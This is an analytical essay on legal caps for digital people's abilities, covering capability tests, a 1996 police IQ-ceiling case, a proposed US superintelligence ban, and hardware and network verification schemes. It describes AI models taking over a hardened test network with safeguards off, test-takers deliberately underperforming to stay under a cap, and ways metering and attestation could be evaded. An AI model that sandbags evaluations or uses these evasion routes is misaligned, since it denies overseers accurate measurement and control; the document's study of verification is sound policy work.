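A test's inability to measure very high ability matters less for a cap than for tracking progress. Enforcing a cap requires knowing whether someone is above the limit, not how far above, so the test needs hard questions only near the limit. Writing them is manageable if the limit lies within the human range. A limit far above that range needs tasks that no human can do but that humans can mark. Some exist, since a computer can check a proof that no human could have found, and a tester can see whether someone has broken into a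 network, but nobody has an equally good way to mark a plan for winning a war.

The questions also have to stay secret. Kwa and colleagues keep most of their tasks private so that developers don't train models on them, even by accident. A digital person who has taken a test remembers the questions, and every copy made afterwards remembers them too, so a regulator would need a constant supply of new ones.

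### Scores that depend on the setup

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Under a legal limit of 75%, Astra would have been over the limit on the adapted setup but not on the standard one, where only Fable would have exceeded it.

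The law could name one standard setup for the exam. This would treat everyone alike, but people could be far more capable outside the exam than in it. Using whichever setup gets the highest score makes more sense for preventing danger. But someone may later find a setup that gets a higher score, so a person who passed in March could fail in June without having changed.

Realistic tests reduce this problem because they copy the conditions in which the harm would occur. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to take over. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models compromised the network without help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had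 not planted any vulnerabilities in it, so the models had to do original security research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

This test is much closer to a real attack than a written exam is, but the conditions still favoured the attacker. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows that these models can take over a well-protected network that nobody is watching, but not whether they would beat an alert security team.

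GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 per run. If a digital person could hire such a model at that price, with its safeguards off, capping the person's own hacking skill would add little protection. A cap on a skill only makes sense if it is above the level people can easily buy, or if the law also restricts what they can buy.

### Why a low score proves so little

Test results give only a lower bound on ability. A high score shows that a person can do something, but a low score shows only that they didn't do it on that occasion, with those tools and in the time allowed. This is a problem for a cap, because the regulator needs an upper bound to know that a person can't do the dangerous thing.

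This also makes tests much better at showing that a digital person exceeds a cap than at showing that they are under it. GPT-6.2 Astra proved its ability by breaking into the simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier failures could have meant either that it lacked the skill or that it needed better software around it.

More testing helps, but slowly. If a person fails all of n independent attempts, a standard rule of thumb gives, with 95% confidence:

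highest plausible chance of success per attempt ≈ 3/n

Thirty failures in a row are therefore compatible with a 10% chance of success on each attempt. Someone with that chance would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A tester needs about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 1%. The attempts also wouldn't be independent if the person learned from each one, unless the tester restored the person to the same saved state every time.

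The rule also assumes that people try as hard in the test as they would outside it, but someone who benefits from a low score may underperform on purpose. Most exams don't have this problem because candidates want to do well. A cap gives people a reason to score low, and that reason is strongest for the few people the law is meant to stop.

### A police applicant who scored too high

At least one city has refused to interview job applicants who scored too high on a test of cognitive ability. In March 1996 Robert Jordan and 500 other applicants for police jobs in southeastern Connecticut took a screening exam that included the Wonderlic test. Jordan scored 33. According to the Second Circuit's *Jordan v. City of New London* (2000), New London interviewed only applicants who scored between 20 and 27, because it believed overqualified officers would get bored and leave after expensive training.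 ABC News' *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops* gives the average score for American police officers as 21 to 22, equivalent to an IQ of about 104.

Jordan, who was 46, first suspected age discrimination. After the city explained that his score was the reason, he sued, arguing that the policy denied him equal protection of the law. The district court ruled for the city in 1999 without a trial, and the appeals court agreed in August 2000.

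The courts held the city to a low standard. Jordan had evidence that high scorers are not less satisfied in their jobs, but the Second Circuit held that this didn't matter, because the city's decision had to be rational but not necessarily correct. It was enough that the city believed high scorers would be less satisfied, based on the test maker's materials and a letter from the group that ran the exam. The test maker's own materials gave different ranges. The manual suggested a minimum of 22 for a patrol officer and an acceptable range from two points below that to six above (20 to 28), while another document gave roughly 18 to 30. Jordan scored above both ranges, but an applicant who scored 28 would have been suitable according to the manual and still have scored too high for New London.

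Drafters should be careful about relying on this case. The ruling is a summary order that the Second Circuit barred from use as precedent. The courts also applied their most lenient standard, because Jordan conceded that nobody has a fundamental right to be a police officer and that he didn't belong to a group the courts specially protect. Digital people could dispute both points, because a cap on how well they may think affects their whole lives and singles them out for running on computers.

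A court upheld New London's ceiling on test scores although nobody had shown that it reduced turnover. Legislators could set an equally speculative ceiling for digital people unless the law required them to show that higher scores mean greater danger.

### A US bill that bans abilities

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would limit AI systems by what they can do. It has not become law, and Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass Congress. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the bill would ban an AI system as superintelligence if it outperformed humans at most cognitive tasks, or if it could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do so. The bill would also limit computing,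 by making developers temporarily stop work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations.

The bill also covers systems with what it calls precursor characteristics, or traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six of these traits and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers.

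Reason objects that today's AI already has these traits, and the sponsors' press release claims that current models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the sponsors want to halt advanced AI and may be content for the ban to cover existing systems. The ban's vague wording is harder to defend, because the penalties include prison and apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Reason points out that people could argue about whether METR's estimated doubling of Anthropic's pace counts as "greatly" accelerating research. It's also unclear which system would have the trait if a hundred models each contributed a little.

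The definition of superintelligence in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar that predates the bill's introduction, would work badly for digital people. It includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. An emulation of an average adult matches human performance by design, so it would be illegal even at ordinary human speed. The summary also covers systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and almost any software mind is easy to copy or, given the hardware, to speed up. An emulated AI researcher would risk having the first precursor trait just by being good at their job.

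A law for digital people could still name abilities, but it would have to set a test and a maximum score for each one. For example, it might forbid anyone from being able to take over a specified kind of network within 24 hours in more than one out of ten test attempts. Such limits would be much narrower than the bill's traits and would need frequent revision, but people could find out whether they were breaking the law.

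### What someone over the limit would have to do

A digital person whose test scores exceed the cap can't give up skill the way they could switch off excess chips. Under the proposal in the Sanders and Casar summary, a new federal agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of superintelligent systems. Destruction would kill a digital person, so a law that recognises digital people as persons would need another remedy.

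Removing a skill would mean editing the person's mind. Nobody knows how to find all the synapses that hold one ability in a human brain, and a skill such as attacking networks overlaps with the skills of defending them and programming. The regulator could instead restore a saved state from before the person learned the skill. Someone who crossed the limit after five years of study would lose every other memory of those years, and could start studying again the next day.

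Slowing down a digital person who is over the limit would make them less dangerous in an emergency. It wouldn't bring them under the limit, because their score wouldn't fall on a test that allows enough subjective time.

A milder approach is to let people keep the ability but restrict what they may do with it. Jordan lost a chance at one job, but his mind was left unchanged. The law could similarly bar high scorers from working on power grids without supervision, or require a licence for access to certain laboratories. A high score would be one of several possible triggers for restrictions, not an offence in itself. But this approach gives up the aim of keeping anyone from becoming that capable, and it depends on the restrictions holding against the people who are best at getting around them.

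Without such a remedy, a student could go over the limit and break the law by reading a textbook, and people close to the limit would have a reason to stop studying. Emulations of gifted people would be over the limit when they first woke up. A regulator could test people before the scan and refuse those who score too high, but someone with a fatal illness might then lose their only chance of survival because of a high score in chemistry.

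### When a test exposes the mind

An examiner can score what a person does while leaving their mental content private. In a cyber range, the examiner needs to see only the commands sent and whether the person breaks into the target system. This reveals some things about the person, such as which methods they know, but biological humans reveal as much in any practical exam.

Some dangers are harder to test for without intruding on a person's privacy. To find out whether someone knows how to make a nerve agent, an examiner has to ask about nerve agents, and the answers reveal what the person has studied. The questions may also teach the person something. Tests of motives or loyalty intrude further, because they measure what the person wants. A cap on ability doesn't require tests of motives or loyalty, and a drafter could explicitly exclude them.

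Examiners are tempted to pry mainly because low scores are weak evidence that someone lacks an ability. An examiner who doubts a poor result will want to read the private reasoning behind it or search the person's stored memories for the missing skill, which turns the test into an inspection of their thoughts. An examiner could also test a saved copy of the person hundreds of times, deleting it after each attempt. That would provide the 300 failures needed for a 1% upper bound on the person's success rate, but it would also create and end 300 lives, and the original would never remember what the examiner had asked.

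## Checking compliance without reading the mind

Outside verification means checking a limit from hardware, traffic, records or behaviour, without reading what a person thinks, remembers, wants or feels. Nobody has built such checks for digital people, but researchers have proposed many for AI treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says an inspector has to confirm that an operator has described its declared computing accurately and that it isn't doing any other computing. Most of the technology helps only with checking declared computing.

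Treaty designers want to keep the operator's trade secrets from the inspector. A digital person also has to worry about the operator, the company that runs the computers, which could read their whole mind unless something prevents it. A check that hides their thoughts from the inspector may still leave those thoughts open to the operator.

Two 2026 surveys by the computer scientist Samar Ansari rate how ready these methods are. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April) covers 20 methods that work on chips and data centres, and *Beyond Training* (September) covers 20 for AI systems in use. The ratings are deployable now, near-term, in need of research, and speculative. In the September survey, "deployable" means only that a major company already uses the underlying technology, not that the method would withstand a determined cheat.

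### Buildings, electricity and chips

The least intrusive evidence comes from outside the building. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and have cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. In April, Ansari rated coarse power monitoring as deployable now. An inspector can use it to estimate the most computing a site could do. For example, a site that draws 10 megawatts has enough power for about 10,000 H100 chips, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Power use alone doesn't show what the chips are doing, so an inspector can't use it to distinguish AI from climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection of AI training would raise false alarms.

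Baker and colleagues point out that small deployments could hide within the sensors' margin of error. How much this matters depends on c, the operations one mind needs per subjective second. Suppose an inspector can account for 95% of the power in a data centre with 10,000 chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The other 5% could power 500 chips. Those could run 500 people at speed 1 if c is 10¹⁵, but only one person at speed 0.05 if c is 10¹⁹.

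A sensor on each chip shows much more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, answering queries and training. A detector learned only the patterns of permitted work (idling and answering queries) and flagged anything that didn't match. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised it. When training alternated with permitted work, the detector caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

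The same method might let an inspector catch a second copy taking turns with a permitted person. But Kimpson used one chip and a small model, and the permitted work consisted of a few repetitive tasks. A person's life is less repetitive, and the inspector would have to record enough of it to know what is normal.

The inspector also needs to know that the baseline recording accurately represents permitted work. When Kimpson left one kind of permitted work out of the recording, the detector raised constant alarms, which made the fault obvious. But if the operator runs forbidden work during the recording, the detector can miss that work later without any sign of trouble. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors review the code while they record the baseline and monitor only power use afterwards. For a digital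 person, that would mean inspecting their program during one supervised session, but not necessarily their memories.

Inspectors have to enter a facility to count its chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that in less than a year, governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations and have inspectors count chips by serial number. They estimate that seals that reveal tampering would take one to five years. Inspectors also need a way to tell whether a chip has moved between visits. One method is to send the chip a random number and time its signed reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds proves that the chip is within 300 kilometres. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this method would take two to four years, and warn that anyone who extracts a chip's secret key could sign replies from somewhere else.

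*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes these timing checks as not invasive, but says it is relatively invasive to ask owners to return randomly chosen chips at short notice. A digital person running on one of those chips might have to move to another machine or pause before their host could hand it over.

### Cables and network traffic

The chips that run an emulation have to exchange data constantly, so slow wiring between them limits the emulation's speed. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing data centres into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. This is meant to prevent chips from training large AI models together while still letting them answer queries. Inspectors could check the wiring with visits and cameras, without seeing any code.

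An emulation that needs 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would take up 79 pods of H100 chips. Slow links between the pods would limit its speed until someone found a way to run it with less traffic between them. A mind that needs only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could in theory reach speed 128 inside one pod, without using the slow links.

Inspectors can also monitor what enters and leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that computes a hash of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal the data. The inspector receives only the hashes. Later they pick some at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which tests it without showing it to the inspector. If a fraction p of the records is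 false and the inspector checks k of them:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. A splitter in the optical fibre lets the operator see every bit that goes to the inspector, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. This is only a design so far. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

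The device makes it hard for an operator to get the results of secret computing out unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the computing itself. It is more useful against AI developers than against digital people, because a trained AI model is a very large file, while a hidden digital person who spent a subjective century planning a coup could fit the plan on a few pages.

It would also intrude more on privacy, because the operator has to keep everything the device has hashed for as long as the agreement requires. For a digital person, this archive would contain every letter and conversation they had with the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues place the device where traffic is already decrypted, although it can hash encrypted traffic if the operator stores the keys. A law for digital people could let each person hold their own keys and unlock only the records the inspector samples.

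### Counting operations

A counter on the chip would measure computing directly. H100 chips already have counters for their operations, but the manufacturer designed them for debugging, and the operator can access them through the chip's firmware. A counter that a cheating operator can't alter needs new hardware. Ansari describes a design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100.

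Ansari rated such counters as needing research, and cited an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. By that estimate, a cap passed at the end of 2026 that depended on these counters wouldn't cover most chips until mid-2032 at the earliest, and perhaps not until the end of 2034.

AI companies already use software to count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens the customer may never see, because they charge for them. In September, Ansari rated this kind of metering as deployable now. It would suit artificial people who resemble language models, but the inspector would have to trust the company's own figures.

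Even a perfect counter can't distinguish ten copies at speed 1 from one copy at speed 10.

### Proving which program is running

Attestation is a signed statement by trusted hardware about which program it is running. When the program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and signs it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The inspector compares the hash with a list of approved programs. A match proves that a genuine chip loaded an approved program, but not that the program does what its approvers believe it does. The check reveals nothing about the person's thoughts, as long as the hash covers the program but not the mind's changing state.

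Confidential computing, the hardware feature that provides attestation, also encrypts data while the chip is using it. Cloud companies sell it to customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data, and a digital person would want it for the same reason. Attestation is more intrusive than a power meter, but the encryption that comes with it could give a digital person more privacy than someone whom nobody inspects.

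In the April survey, Ansari rated attestation on AI chips as needing research before a treaty could rely on it, partly because the versions available then couldn't cover a program that runs on several chips. In September, Ansari rated attestation of AI models in use as near-term, since cloud companies have suitable hardware but don't yet offer it with their models. Within a few years, a host might be able to attest a digital person whose mind fits on one chip, but because of the single-chip limit, attesting one who needs 10,000 chips could take much longer.

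Trusted hardware has a worrying security record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in its own and AMD's trusted-hardware technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Someone who compromised a digital person's chip could both fake the person's compliance and expose their mind. Ansari argues that inspectors should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because unbreakable hardware is an unrealistic standard.

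### Proofs and replays

Cryptographic proofs replace some of the trust in chips with mathematics. The operator can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular program turned one state into another, without revealing either state. In September Ansari rated such proofs for AI models as needing research, which on that survey's scale means roughly five to ten years. Researchers have produced proofs for small models, but proofs for leading models take orders of magnitude more time and computing than is commercially practical.

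A digital person could reduce the computing needed for proofs by proving only a sample of their life. Suppose that proving one subjective second takes 1,000 times as much computing as living it. For a person running at speed 1, proving one randomly chosen second per day would add about 1.2% to their computing. The computer would have to publish hashes of the person's state throughout the day, so that nobody could alter the chosen second afterwards without being detected. Daily sampling would soon catch a permanent change to the program, but would have only a 4% chance of catching a forbidden program that ran for one hour.

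A cheaper option for AI developers is to re-run a randomly chosen piece of work in a facility that both sides guard and check whether the result matches. Only a short answer such as "pass" or "fail" leaves the facility. For a digital person, this would mean running part of their life again. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that two identical runs contain twice as much experience as one, an inspector who randomly picked the worst hour of someone's life would make a person suffer it again. The replay would also be an extra copy, so a copy limit would need an exception for inspections.

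### Reading the running state

The most intrusive check is to inspect the running mind directly. AI companies already do something similar with their models. In September Ansari rated reading a model's written reasoning as deployable now, but warned that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running filters over every prompt, tool use and output to find forbidden research. Companies could fairly easily extend their existing filters to detect such research, but would struggle to prove to outside inspectors that the filters covered everything.

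Reading everyone's thoughts would not solve the problem of undeclared computing, because an inspector could know every thought of every person in one data centre and still not know whether there was another.

### Which checks suit which quantities

Computing power and memory are the easiest to check, because counting chips shows the maximum available of both, whatever software the chips run. If the legal limit is below that maximum, inspectors also need counters to measure how much is used. High-bandwidth memory comes from three manufacturers and sits on chips that inspectors can track in a register. Ordinary server memory is much more common, so a cap on all the memory holding a mind would require closer inspection of each building.

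Speed needs a trusted clock. If an attested program advances an emulation by exactly 0.1 milliseconds per step, the chip can sign the number of completed steps whenever the inspector asks. At speed 1 the count rises by 36 million an hour, so a rise of 72 million means an average speed of 2. The inspector should use their own clock, since the operator could alter the computer's. Without attestation, the inspector has to work out speed from the computing rate C and the number of copies N:

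s = C / (N × c)

Any error in c carries over to the result. If programmers have halved c without telling the inspector, someone at speed 20 will appear to be at speed 10.

A limit on copies needs a register that ties each running person to particular hardware. Manufacturers could build chips that run only minds with a valid certificate, and the operator could encrypt each mind so that only registered chips can decrypt it. Losing the keys would mean losing the person, so someone would have to hold spares, and whoever held a spare could start an unregistered copy. The register also does nothing about a mind that was scanned or copied before registration and is running on hardware the inspector doesn't know about.

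To check the design, the inspector needs a hash of the program that excludes the person's memories, because a hash of both would change at every moment. The program's hash stays the same while the person learns, but it also stays the same if an engineer edits the person's state directly. To detect such edits, the inspector would need proofs or replays showing that each state followed from the one before.

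Test scores depend on the person's cooperation, since no hardware check can show whether they tried, though one can help show who took the test. For AI, Scher and Thiergart suggest confirming that the tested model has the same code and weights as the model in use. A digital person's state keeps changing, so the inspector would need a chain of signed states leading from the exam back to the person's usual computer.

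| What is checked | What must be trusted | What is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power: chips present, or operations on their counters | The chip register, and the chip maker if there are counters | Size of the site, and with counters how busy the person is |
| Memory: chips and memory modules in the building | The inventory, and seals or cameras between visits | Roughly how large a mind or archive the site can hold |
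| Subjective speed: signed step counts against the inspector's clock | The attested program and the chip's key | When the person pauses, slows down or hurries |
| Copies: certificates of running people | A complete register of hardware, and whoever holds spare keys | Where each person runs, and who is a copy of whom |
| Design: hash of the program | The chip, and whoever approved the program | Software version, which may reveal a medical treatment |
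| Test scores: answers and actions in an exam | The person's effort, and proof of who took the exam | Skills, methods and some knowledge |

### What meters reveal about thoughts

None of the checks in the table involves reading mental content, apart from what a person shows in an exam. But meter readings can still reveal some of it. Chatbots usually send their replies in small encrypted packets while they are still writing. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft showed that an eavesdropper who can't decrypt the packets can often tell the topic of a conversation from their sizes and timing. They tested 28 language models and estimate that, on many of them, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the conversations about a sensitive topic such as money laundering without any false alarms, even if there were 10,000 other conversations for each one on that topic.

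Electric current leaks information too. In one of Kimpson's tests, the detector was trained only on current recorded while the chip was writing answers or idling. It flagged all of the current from reading prompts as unfamiliar, so current alone is enough to tell whether this model is reading or writing.

An emulation could reveal much more, depending on its code. Event-driven code does most of its computing when neurons fire. If one group of chips runs the visual cortex and another runs the regions involved in fear, their counters would show when each is active, much as a brain scanner does. Nobody knows how much an observer could infer from this, but a drafter who asked only for "operations per chip" would be getting more than they intended.

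Code that updates every neuron at every step does the same amount of work whatever the person is thinking, so its counters reveal little besides speed. But it needs far more computing than event-driven code, so under a computing cap, a person who insisted on it for privacy might have to live at a hundredth of the speed that event-driven code would allow.

### Making the meters less revealing

The law could require less detail. Kimpson's sensor took about 200,000 readings a second, or 35 gigabytes a day for one chip. A meter that reported once an hour whether the person had stayed under the limit would produce 24 yes-or-no results a day.

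A coarser meter also misses short bursts. If the limit is speed 10 and the meter reports only the hourly average, a person could do an hour's allowed thinking in 36 seconds at speed 1,000 and stay paused for the rest. Readings every minute would limit them to 0.6 seconds per minute at that speed, but would reveal much more about their day. Rounding the readings loses less, because a report of "below 8", "8 to 10" or "above 10" hides most of the variation in a person's speed but is still precise near the limit.

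Delaying reports helps keep a person's current plans and conversations private. The computer could publish a hash of its readings at once and reveal the readings a month later, as in Cankaya and colleagues' scheme. The delay doesn't make the readings less accurate, but a person at speed 1,000 lives through 82 subjective years in 30 days. Delayed reports can therefore work for a yearly allowance of thinking, but not for preventing a fast attack.

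Sealed counters keep their readings inside the chip and report only the answer needed to check compliance. A sealed counter could check speed every second and report once a day whether the speed ever exceeded 10. This would catch short bursts while revealing almost nothing else. But because inspectors never see the readings, they could miss a counter that is wrong by a factor of two. To catch such errors, they would have to test randomly chosen chips with workloads of known speed. The counters also still need years of research.

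Network traffic is harder to disguise. McDonald and Bar Or tested padding packets to random sizes, sending several tokens together and adding fake packets. Each made the topic harder to guess, but none stopped the leak completely. Cankaya and colleagues' device would change packet timing to prevent operators from hiding messages in it, which should also make timing less useful to eavesdroppers. A person could hide their activity from a power meter by keeping the chips busy with meaningless work, but the inspector would find it hard to tell that work from a hidden copy.

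False alarms could undo much of this protection, because inspectors will want to open sealed records after each alarm. Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if it were typical, a person running on 10,000 chips would cause more than a thousand false alarms an hour. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous signs in steps, from asking for clarification up to temporarily pausing a cluster. Pausing a cluster of digital people would switch off everyone on it, most of whom would probably have nothing to do with the alarm.

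### Hardware that a state hides

In a September survey, Ansari judges none of the 20 methods adequate against a state that runs the systems itself. Inspectors can put meters and seals only on hardware they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them using public information. They think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. If a state deliberately concealed its hardware, they think nobody could rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

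At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per mind, a site with 100,000 H100s could run 100,000 people at speed 1, or a hundred at speed 1,000. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s per mind, it could run ten people at speed 1. Hidden hardware is therefore a much greater threat to a cap on digital people if minds turn out to need little compute.

Baker and colleagues also discuss methods that rely on people instead of machines, namely whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need little new technology, but whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Hidden digital people would also be witnesses, and any one of them could reveal the site by getting a message out. But a state could run only copies of its most loyal official, and those copies could replace much of the human staff who might talk.

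Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty meant to shrink the problem by moving large clusters into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. It would also track new chips from the factory, and if that worked, a state's hidden stock would stop growing. Governments would still have to find the chips already missing, and each improvement in emulation software would let a state run more digital people on them.

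## Writing a cap that combines several limits

Each of the six quantities leaves something out, so a drafter will probably want to limit several at once. The limits interact, and one that looks strict on its own may have no effect once another is in place. One way to check for this is to write a cap for a single person and work out its effects. The numbers in this example are invented.

### A cap for one person

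Nadia is an emulation. Her mind needs 10¹⁷ operations per subjective second and 1 petabyte (PB, or 1,000 TB) of fast memory. The law allows her and all her copies a combined total of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 2 PB.

The memory limit allows at most two resident copies (copies in fast memory at the same time). The computing limit allows a total thinking rate of 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁷ = 10. Nadia can therefore run one copy at speed 10 or two at speed 5 each.

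Programmers then get her running on only 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second, in the same amount of memory. Her thinking rate may now reach 100, at which one copy gets through a year of thought in less than four days, although nobody has broken or amended the law.

The legislature responds with two more limits. No copy may run faster than speed 2, and no more than two copies may run at once. Her thinking rate falls to 4. In general:

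highest thinking rate = the smaller of C/c and N × s

Here C is the computing limit, c is the number of operations she needs per subjective second, N is the number of copies the law allows, and s is the speed it allows. For Nadia, C/c is 100 and N × s is 4. The computing limit would slow her only if c rose above 2.5 × 10¹⁷, and even her old program needed less than that. Once the law limits speed and copies, the original computing limit no longer restricts her thinking on either program.

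Two copies at speed 2 use 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 4% of the allowance. The other 96% could go to a larger design or to tools.

With that much spare computing, each copy could use 25 times as many operations per subjective second without breaking the speed limit. Nadia couldn't add neurons, because her two copies already fill the 2 PB. But engineers could give her existing neurons more complex learning rules, if the rules took little extra memory. She could also shut down one copy and double the size of the other.

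Nadia can use the spare computing, equivalent to about 960 H100 chips, to run tools. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open AI models take up about 1 TB. If the memory limit covers only Nadia's mind, she can run such models alongside her two copies. If it also covers tools, she has to give up a copy first, which frees enough memory for about a thousand such models.

### Two ways to close the gap

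The legislature could lower the computing allowance. Nadia needs 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to run two copies at speed 2, so a limit of 5 × 10¹⁶ would leave her a small margin.

| Limits and program | Highest thinking rate | Share of computing used at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and 2 PB, old program | 10 | 100% |
| Same limits, new program | 100 | 100% |
| Speed 2 and two copies added, old program | 4 | 40% |
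| Speed 2 and two copies added, new program | 4 | 4% |
| Computing cut to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, new program | 4 | 80% |
| Computing cut to 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, old program | 0.5 | 100% |

The last row shows what she could lose from this. If she distrusts the new program and goes back to the old one, she can run only one copy at half human speed, or two at a quarter. Treatment for an illness could have a similar effect. If it doubled the operations her mind needs, her thinking rate would fall from 4 to 2.5. The next improvement in software would also reopen the gap. If c fell tenfold again, 92% of the lower allowance would be free.

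The legislature could instead keep the allowance at 10¹⁸ and require approval for changes to her design. Nadia could then return to her old program at full speed if the law exempted programs she had used before. But she would have to wait for approval before a treatment that changed her design, and perhaps before fixing a bug. A design limit also wouldn't restrict her use of tools, so she could still use the spare computing to run AI models.

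The better method depends on which danger the legislature wants to prevent. Lowering the allowance restricts tools, if the law counts them toward it, and designs that need much more computing. A legislature that mainly fears a mind of higher quality needs a design limit whatever the allowance is, because a better arrangement of the same neurons may need no extra operations.

If tools are the main worry, the law could give Nadia one allowance for her mind and another for tools, and set the tool allowance at whatever biological people may use. This would treat her more fairly than a single allowance, which makes her choose between thinking and using software. But inspectors would need a way to tell her mind from her tools when both run on the same chips.

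### "And" or "or"

Nadia obeys the law only if she stays within every limit, so each added limit makes the cap stricter. When a law uses several criteria to decide whom a duty applies to, an extra criterion can make the law stricter or looser, depending on how the drafter joins it to the others.

As Ansari describes it, US Executive Order 14110 (rescinded in January 2025) required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10²⁰ operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking. A company with slower networking had no duty to report under this rule, however many chips it owned. If exceeding either limit had been enough, the order would have covered many more clusters, including some with fast networks and few chips.

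Suppose a regulator has three measures of danger. Each flags 80% of dangerous people and 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for starting a review | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 80% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 99.2% | 14.3% |
| At least two of the three | 89.6% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three looks best here, because it does better than a single measure in both columns. Real measures would do less well, because computing use rises with speed and with the number of copies. The same people would tend to exceed all three limits, so the rows would differ less. Requiring two also misses anyone who is extreme in only one way, such as a person with an ordinary score on every test who runs at speed 1,000. If a quantity is dangerous by itself, exceeding its limit should be enough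 to start a review.

### How the EU designates AI models

The EU's AI Act uses both a compute threshold and a regulator's judgement to decide which general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk" and so carry extra duties. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is that the Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

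When it designates a model this way, the Commission has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists seven:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the computation used in training, or estimates of its cost, duration or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
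- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end-users

Only the criterion on reach includes a number. The annex doesn't specify how many criteria a model has to meet or how much each one counts, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission could therefore designate a small model that is unusually good at something dangerous, which a fixed formula might miss. But developers can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate their model.

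A weighted score would be more predictable. Ansari cites Watson's proposal for a weighted framework that covers several sources of capability, not just computing. But it lets people trade one criterion against another. If Nadia's law used such a score, she could offset a dangerous increase in speed by giving up some harmless memory.

A legislature would have to change Annex XIII before using it for people. It mentions neither speed nor the number of running copies, although "scalability" comes close. A person's reach is a poor sign of danger, since a popular singer may have ten million listeners. The criterion on tools is more useful because it would draw attention to Nadia's spare computing (960 chips' worth), which the limits on speed and copies don't cover.

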